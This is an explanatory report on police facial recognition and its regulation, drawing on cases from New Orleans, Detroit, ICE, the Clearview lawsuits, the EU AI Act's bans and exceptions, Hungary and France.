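Until April 2025, the network sent live alerts to city police officers. Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick then paused them because they might be illegal, a month before The Washington Post revealed the arrangement. She still wanted the technology, and told the council that police had "seen the benefit of a real-time immediate alert", as quoted in Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. Her officers had used facial recognition to identify one of ten inmates who escaped from jail that May.

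Two council members proposed an ordinance to expand police use of facial recognition, but one of them withdrew it in August 2025. His mayoral campaign said the proposal needed further study, including of a new state law on immigration enforcement, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Kirkpatrick has also suggested that the city build its own network. An undated draft of the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* would allow officers to use facial recognition to locate, among others, people wanted on arrest warrants, missing people and suspects in the listed crimes.

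The pause seems to have been only partial. Lagarde told WWNO that Project NOLA still sent the police "unsolicited" tips because it keeps track of whom they are looking for. San Francisco's exception for unrequested matches has the same weakness, since police need not ask an organisation that already knows whom they want. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), written for the ACLU, which opposes the programme, reports that New Orleans officers also kept asking for matches. It cites emails, obtained from the department by a researcher, in which officers sent Lagarde photographs of suspects in November 2025. When the researcher complained, the department replied that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition.

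Besides sending alerts, Project NOLA keeps footage for 30 days, and its operators can search it to reconstruct where someone went. One officer asked for video of a suspect recorded before a robbery.

Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a government's because the home and business owners who host the cameras can unplug them. But the people being scanned have no such choice. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, calls the arrangement a "shell game" that could let police avoid the constitutional limits they would face if they tracked people themselves. The risk is greater because open-records laws do not cover Project NOLA as they would a police department.

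Project NOLA's camera system is still operating, although the city council refused to authorise it. New Orleans has, however, avoided one new source of surveillance. Ludwig (2026) reports in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police* that city leaders announced on 31 August 2026 that the city would not apply to a $300 million federal programme that pays for policing technology in exchange for help with deportations.

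### How a search led to Robert Williams's arrest

Detroit's police kept facial recognition, but a lawsuit by Robert Williams led them to accept limits on how they use its results. They had arrested Williams, a Black man, outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, for a theft he had not committed.

The thief had taken several watches from a Detroit shop in 2018. Detectives had a poor-quality still from the shop's camera, and the Michigan State Police searched for the face in a database that included driving-licence photographs. An old picture of Williams was among the results. The report sent to Detroit warned that the match was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

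A detective then put Williams's picture in a line-up of six photographs and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who had seen the video but not the theft itself. She picked Williams, and police used her choice to obtain an arrest warrant. Her choice added little independent evidence because she had done much the same as the software, choosing a face that resembled the one in the video. A large database can easily contain an innocent lookalike. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

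In the June 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its rules. Police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face search or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. They need separate evidence connecting the person to the crime, such as a phone record that places the suspect at the scene. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which facial recognition contributed to an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

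A ban on arrests based only on a match would probably not have prevented Williams's arrest, because the detective also had the contractor's identification. The rule on line-ups addresses what went wrong. In 2022 Colorado's Senate passed a bill to stop police treating a match as probable cause for an arrest, according to Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing*. The effect of such a rule still depends on what other evidence police may add to the match.

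### Why city bans do not bind federal agents

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state and local law, and a city cannot regulate how federal officers carry out federal duties. Portland's ordinance for businesses expressly exempts the US government. A city can refuse to run searches for federal agents or give them its own data, though state law may limit its power to refuse. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told WWNO that the idea of a city-owned system in New Orleans had stalled because "nothing in a city ordinance could protect people" if the state or federal government demanded access.

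A city ban on facial recognition stops local police from using it, but not federal immigration officers. Leaked emails revealed in June 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs and returns possible identities with personal details. According to a Department of Homeland Security document, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government may keep the pictures for 15 years, including those of US citizens.

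Illinois and Chicago challenged the scans in January 2026 as part of a wider lawsuit over immigration enforcement. The suit relies on limits to federal power because a local ordinance would not be enough to stop the scans.

Federal agencies also buy searches from Clearview. In September 2025 ICE agreed to a contract worth up to about $3.75 million, for the stated purpose of investigating child exploitation and assaults on officers. Customs and Border Protection bought access in early 2026. Project NOLA says it sends matches to federal agencies too, so a local network that the city never approved can help them find people.

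### Illinois and the lawsuits against Clearview

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. Before a private company collects someone's biometric data, including a scan of their face geometry, it must tell them in writing and get their written consent. It may not sell the data. People can sue without proving any harm beyond the violation itself, and can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The law does not apply to government agencies, or to contractors while they are working for Illinois state or local bodies.

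The ACLU sued Clearview under the Act in 2020. Clearview argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave it the right to gather and analyse public photographs. In 2021 an Illinois judge let the case proceed. She accepted that making face templates had some connection to speech, but found that the state could require consent to protect privacy. Under the decision, Clearview could still look at public photographs but needed permission to take biometric measurements from them.

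The two sides settled in May 2022, when Clearview agreed to permanently deny most private companies and individuals nationwide access to its database. It also agreed not to sell access to Illinois state or local agencies, including the police, for five years. The limit on private customers is probably the most effective restriction on Clearview so far, but the settlement does not stop sales to police in other states or to federal agencies. The company did not have to delete its whole database. Illinois residents can ask it to block their faces from search results, but they must first send it a photograph.

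Other people's claims continued as a class action, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone affected. Clearview could not have paid the full damages. If half of Illinois's roughly 12.8 million residents were in its database, even $1,000 each would total $6.4 billion. A 2024 estimate valued the company at $225 million. The lawyers therefore negotiated a stake of about 23%, worth nearly $52 million at that valuation. Claimants would receive money if the company was sold or went public, or they could take a share of its revenue instead.

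A federal judge approved the Clearview settlement in March 2025 over objections from 22 states and the District of Columbia. They objected that it did not require Clearview to change its conduct and that it made compensation depend on the company's success. People who had sued to stop Clearview from using their faces would therefore have gained if it sold more searches. Supporters could reply that a bankrupt company would have paid nothing. A federal appeals court later vacated the settlement over a conflict within the class, Law360 reported, leaving the claims unresolved.

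## The EU AI Act's limits on facial recognition

Unlike Britain and the United States, the European Union has passed a law with specific rules for live facial recognition (LFR) by police. The AI Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers many kinds of artificial intelligence. Its prohibitions include police use of LFR in public places, with exceptions, and building face databases by untargeted scraping. It treats most other systems for identifying strangers by their faces as "high-risk", which means they are legal if their makers and users meet certain conditions.

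Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission published guidelines on interpreting them two days later, according to its *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in its overview *Prohibited practices*, so the courts will ultimately decide what the bans mean.

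### What counts as banned live scanning

Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification, the EU's term for LFR, in publicly accessible spaces. It covers only use, so a company may still develop the technology in Europe and sell it. Article 3 defines these terms, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. The ban applies only to systems that meet every part of the definitions.

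A system works in real time if it captures a face, compares it and identifies the person "without a significant delay". Short delays also count as real time, so police cannot avoid the ban by pausing briefly before each search. Recital 17 of the Act's explanatory preamble, as reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, makes the same point. Neither the definition nor the recital specifies how many minutes make a delay significant. One practical test would be whether the person has probably left by the time police get the result.

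"Remote" means the system identifies people without their active involvement, usually at a distance. An airport passport gate is not remote in this sense, because the traveller takes part by scanning a passport and looking into a camera, and the gate only checks that the face matches the passport.

A publicly accessible space is any physical place that an open-ended number of people can enter, such as a shop, station or stadium, whoever owns it and even if they need a ticket. The boundary is less clear elsewhere, and 17 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission how the ban applies around schools (Hojsík, Ódor and colleagues, 2024).

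The Act's definition of law enforcement includes work that others do on behalf of the police. A private camera network like Project NOLA's in New Orleans would probably fall under the ban when officers asked it for live matches. Tips that the network sent to police without being asked would be harder to classify.

### Three exceptions and their conditions

Police may use LFR where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

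- To find missing people or specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation.
- To prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack.
- To locate or identify a suspect in a crime listed in Annex II of the Act, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years. This also covers people who still have to serve a sentence for such a crime.

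Annex II lists 16 kinds of crime, including terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking and armed robbery. Recital 33 says the four-year threshold helps to ensure that an offence is serious enough to justify live facial recognition.

Police can use the exceptions only if their member state has passed a law authorising live facial recognition. A state can permit fewer purposes than the Act does, or none. Before using the system, police must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database, although in urgent cases they can register it afterwards.

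Each use also needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority whose decisions are binding. The judge or authority must see objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate, and must limit it to the time, place and people strictly required. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual".

If there is no time to get approval first, police can start scanning and apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Under Recital 35, also reproduced by DATUREX, they can keep material they acquired lawfully under other rules, which could include ordinary CCTV recordings. Police must notify two national regulators of every use. A match alone cannot justify a decision that harms someone's legal position.

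### A London camera van in an EU city

If police in an EU city parked a van on a shopping street and scanned passers-by for everyone on the watchlist used in Wood Green, the search would be illegal without an exception, because police would be using the system in real time, at a distance and in public. The exceptions cover only some of the people whom London's policy allows on a watchlist.

| People on a London-style watchlist | Could EU police look for them with LFR? |
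|---|---|
| Missing people | Yes |
| Suspects in murder, rape or armed robbery | Yes, if the maximum sentence is at least four years |
| Drug suspects | Possibly for trafficking, not for possession |
| Suspects in theft or immigration offences | Generally no |
| People wanted by the courts | Only for a listed crime |
| Offenders under supervision who are not suspects | No, unless they pose an imminent threat |

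The police could remove the ineligible names, but the location would still be a problem. London's vans mostly go where crime is common. Crime statistics can show that a street has many robberies, but not that a particular murder suspect is likely to walk down it that afternoon. The Act sets no maximum length for a watchlist, but it is hard to see how a judge could find that a deployment on one street specifically targeted each of thousands of people.

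If the country had no law authorising LFR, the deployment would be unlawful regardless of the list. If it had one, a judge or independent authority would have to approve the operation in advance, whereas in London a police officer approves it. The police could not rely on the 24-hour rule because they had planned the deployment. They could more easily complete the rights assessment and registration, and London's practice of having officers check each alert fits the rule against relying on a match alone.

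Under the Act, if police had evidence that a murder suspect would arrive at a certain station on Friday evening, a judge could let them scan there for a few hours with a watchlist containing only the suspect. London's policy has a similar category for operations based on specific intelligence, but the Met rarely uses it. The cameras at the station would still scan every other passenger. The Act limits whom police may look for, where and when, but does not cap how many people they may scan.

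### Retrospective searches and other uses outside the ban

The ban on real-time facial recognition does not apply if police record a crowd and search the recording the next day. The Act treats such retrospective searches as high-risk. Under Article 26(10), police looking for a suspect or a convicted person must get approval from a judge or an administrative authority in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need approval to initially identify a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. A clear picture of someone breaking a shop window would probably qualify. Because police often run a face search to name an unknown suspect, this exemption could cover a large share of searches.

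Article 26(10) also rules out untargeted police searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one, criminal proceedings or a specific missing person. That would protect people who merely appear in footage of a lawful march.

Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification: Much Ado About Nothing?* (2024) criticizes the gap between the rules for live facial recognition (LFR) and those for later searches. LFR lets police stop someone on the spot, which is a reason to regulate it more strictly. But for demonstrators who fear ending up in a police file, a search the next morning is just as threatening.

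The ban does not cover shops and other private operators that scan for their own purposes, though the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data still apply to them. It also does not cover border control areas or prisons, which recital 19 excludes from the definition of publicly accessible spaces. The Act as a whole does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, whether a government agency or a private company runs them. A system that police also use against ordinary crime does not qualify for this exemption.

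According to *Recital 33*, officers also do not need prior approval under the Act to identify someone during an identity check if that person refuses to give a name or cannot prove it. Other EU and national law still applies.

### Scraped databases and companies outside the EU

Article 5(1)(e) bans the sale, supply or use of AI systems that build or enlarge face databases by "untargeted scraping" of pictures from the internet or CCTV, with no exception for police. "Untargeted" describes a crawler that copies whatever faces it finds, which is close to how Clearview collects pictures. It does not cover an officer who saves one suspect's public photographs.

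If Clearview has no European customers, as it says, the ban probably does not apply to it, even when its crawlers copy the faces of people in Rotterdam. Under Article 2, the Act, unlike the GDPR, covers foreign companies mainly if they put a system on the EU market or if the system's results are used in the EU. Article 2 also lists affected people in the EU, but this seems a weak basis for imposing duties on a foreign supplier.

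The legal position could change if American police passed a Clearview match to French police, who then used it. The Act exempts foreign authorities that cooperate with EU police under an agreement with adequate safeguards, but this exemption does not cover their suppliers.

A company that breaches the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, a guide to the prohibitions. Regulators would have the same trouble collecting the fine from Clearview as they have had with its GDPR fines. The scraping ban is therefore more likely to stop a European competitor from copying Clearview than to stop Clearview itself.

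### What the digital omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the digital omnibus. The package did not weaken the two facial recognition bans, which national authorities have been able to enforce since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

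The package did postpone the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include retrospective facial recognition. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start date as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, so it includes Article 26(10), which is in Section 3. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

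Until December 2027, police in the EU do not need approval under the AI Act to search recordings for a face. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the Act's grace period for products already on the market, which may exempt some systems from the new duties for longer. Police must still follow a 2016 EU directive on data protection in law enforcement, which allows them to process biometric data only when strictly necessary.

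The section covering the rights assessment that police must complete before using live facial recognition has also been postponed. But Article 5, which is in force, makes that assessment a condition of approval, so police probably still have to complete it.

### National laws and Hungary's ban on Pride

The ban on police LFR varies across the EU. Sweden's government proposed a law in 2025 to let its police use the exceptions. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from EU cooperation on policing, and recitals 40 and 41 state that the Act's rules on police LFR do not bind them. In August 2025, apparently because of the Act, Czech police switched off a system at Prague airport that had compared passengers' faces with a watchlist.

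In March 2025, by contrast, Hungary's parliament banned events that break a law against showing homosexuality to minors, which in practice meant Pride marches. It also let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attendance became a petty offence with a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500.

Using LFR for this would clearly have broken the AI Act, since attending a march is not one of the listed crimes and does not carry a four-year sentence. But Hungarian police send still pictures to a state forensic institute for comparison, so the government could describe the searches as retrospective. Digital rights groups argued that the system counts as real-time if officers can send in pictures during a march and quickly get names back. The Act's rule on short delays supports their argument, but whether the system counts as real-time depends on how fast the institute replies.

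Budapest Pride went ahead on 28 June 2025 despite the ban, with a crowd that organisers put at well over 100,000. Police announced in July that they would not penalise those who had taken part. The threat of identification may have kept some people at home, but it did not prevent a large turnout. Because attendees had no fines to contest, the march did not lead to a court test of where live searching ends and retrospective searching begins.

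### French police after the October 2026 riots

On the weekend of 17 October 2026, protests in France over the cost of living turned into rioting and looting. Police specialists in Paris looked for suspects in social media videos, then followed them through footage from a network of 80,000 cameras. *How are French police identifying looters?* (2026), an AFP news agency report in The Korea Times, describes an officer tracing four youths almost to their homes this way. The justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced that facial recognition would compare police mugshots with pictures posted online.

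The mugshots come from the TAJ, a national file of people involved in past investigations. It has records on 17 million suspects and 48 million victims, according to Saintoul's parliamentary question *Reconnaissance faciale et fichier de traitement des antécédents judiciaires*. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net notes in *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026) that the file can include people whom police questioned but prosecutors never charged.

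Face searches were no use for many of the looters, because most wore black and covered their faces (Bernard, 2026, *La police utilise Citadel, une IA surpuissante, pour traquer les pilleurs*). Nobody appears to have published how many suspects the face searches identified. Investigators also had Citadel, a program that searches video for a description such as a black balaclava with a green backpack. Its maker says it does not use facial recognition, so the Act's rules on remote biometric identification may not apply to it.

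The AI Act did not restrict those searches, because they were retrospective and Article 26(10) did not yet apply. Even if it had applied, police could have used the exemption for initial identification to identify someone filmed looting, but not to name everyone at a protest. La Quadrature du Net saw Darmanin's plan as a threat to participants in the wider movement, whereas AFP described it as part of the search for looters.

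The legal basis in French law is thin. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Fiche reconnaissance faciale*, the only text that mentions the technology is the 2012 decree on the TAJ, which allows photographs suitable for facial recognition but does not say who may search them or when. France's highest administrative court nevertheless rejected the group's challenge to these searches in 2022, and the interior ministry says the decree permits them after the event.

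Police have also searched the TAJ on the street. Since 2022, their work phones have had an app that photographs a face and searches the file. La Brèche's *Les forces de l’ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026) reports that Ahmed, an 18-year-old apprentice in Marseille, said officers identified him from a photograph in April 2025 without asking for his papers. If his account is right, recital 33's allowance for people who refuse or fail to prove their identity does not cover his case.

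In 2023 the police inspectorate found that officers "very frequently" used the file this way during identity checks, as Biometric Update's *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny* reports. Facial recognition searches of the TAJ rose from 375,000 in 2019 to nearly a million in 2024, but nobody knows how many were illegal. The interior minister said in April 2026 that the street checks were forbidden. In July the investigative outlet Disclose reported that they were continuing, according to a question published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The CNIL has started inspections.

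France has a separate law on algorithmic video surveillance that excludes facial recognition until the end of 2030, according to *Facial Recognition CCTV Ban* (2026), an article by the software vendor CaraComp. The law does not stop police from taking a still from the cameras it covers and searching the TAJ for the face.

### A full ban or wider police powers

The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a full ban on live facial recognition in public. During talks with governments, members of the Parliament considered allowing limited police use in return for concessions elsewhere in the Act (Biometric Update, *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*). The deal they reached that December gave police exceptions to the ban (Biometric Update, *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*).

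Emergencies could be governments' best argument for live facial recognition. If someone abducts a child, searching yesterday's recordings may be too slow, but police could use cameras at railway stations to find the child that evening. A total ban would forbid this even if a judge thought it necessary and the police searched for only one face.

Opponents doubted that the exceptions would stay narrow. Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe* quotes the campaign group's warning that police facial recognition would "effectively become the rule and not the exception". According to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*, the law professor Douwe Korff found a possible loophole in supervised trials of new systems, which need no rights assessment or registration. He feared that police could use such a system in an emergency.

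Some critics reject better rules as a solution. La Quadrature du Net's *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026) demands a ban and opposes even the development of the technology. Ariane Lavrilleux, the Disclose journalist who investigated the French phones, argued to La Brèche that an authoritarian party that won power would find the tools ready to use. Hungary illustrates the risk, because its government could turn facial recognition against marchers just by making their attendance an offence.

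This argument is stronger against retrospective searches than against LFR. A national government cannot add petty offences to the EU's list of crimes that justify LFR, but Article 26(10), which covers retrospective searches, has no such list. If police can search recordings for evidence of any crime, a government can widen what they may search for by criminalising more conduct.

Another ban might not have stopped French officers from using their phones to identify people, since they continued after the minister had told them it was forbidden. Removing the search function from the phones would be more effective. French police did something similar when they disabled facial recognition in the video software BriefCam after Disclose revealed its use, according to another question published by the Assemblée nationale. By then they had been using the software without legal authority for eight years.
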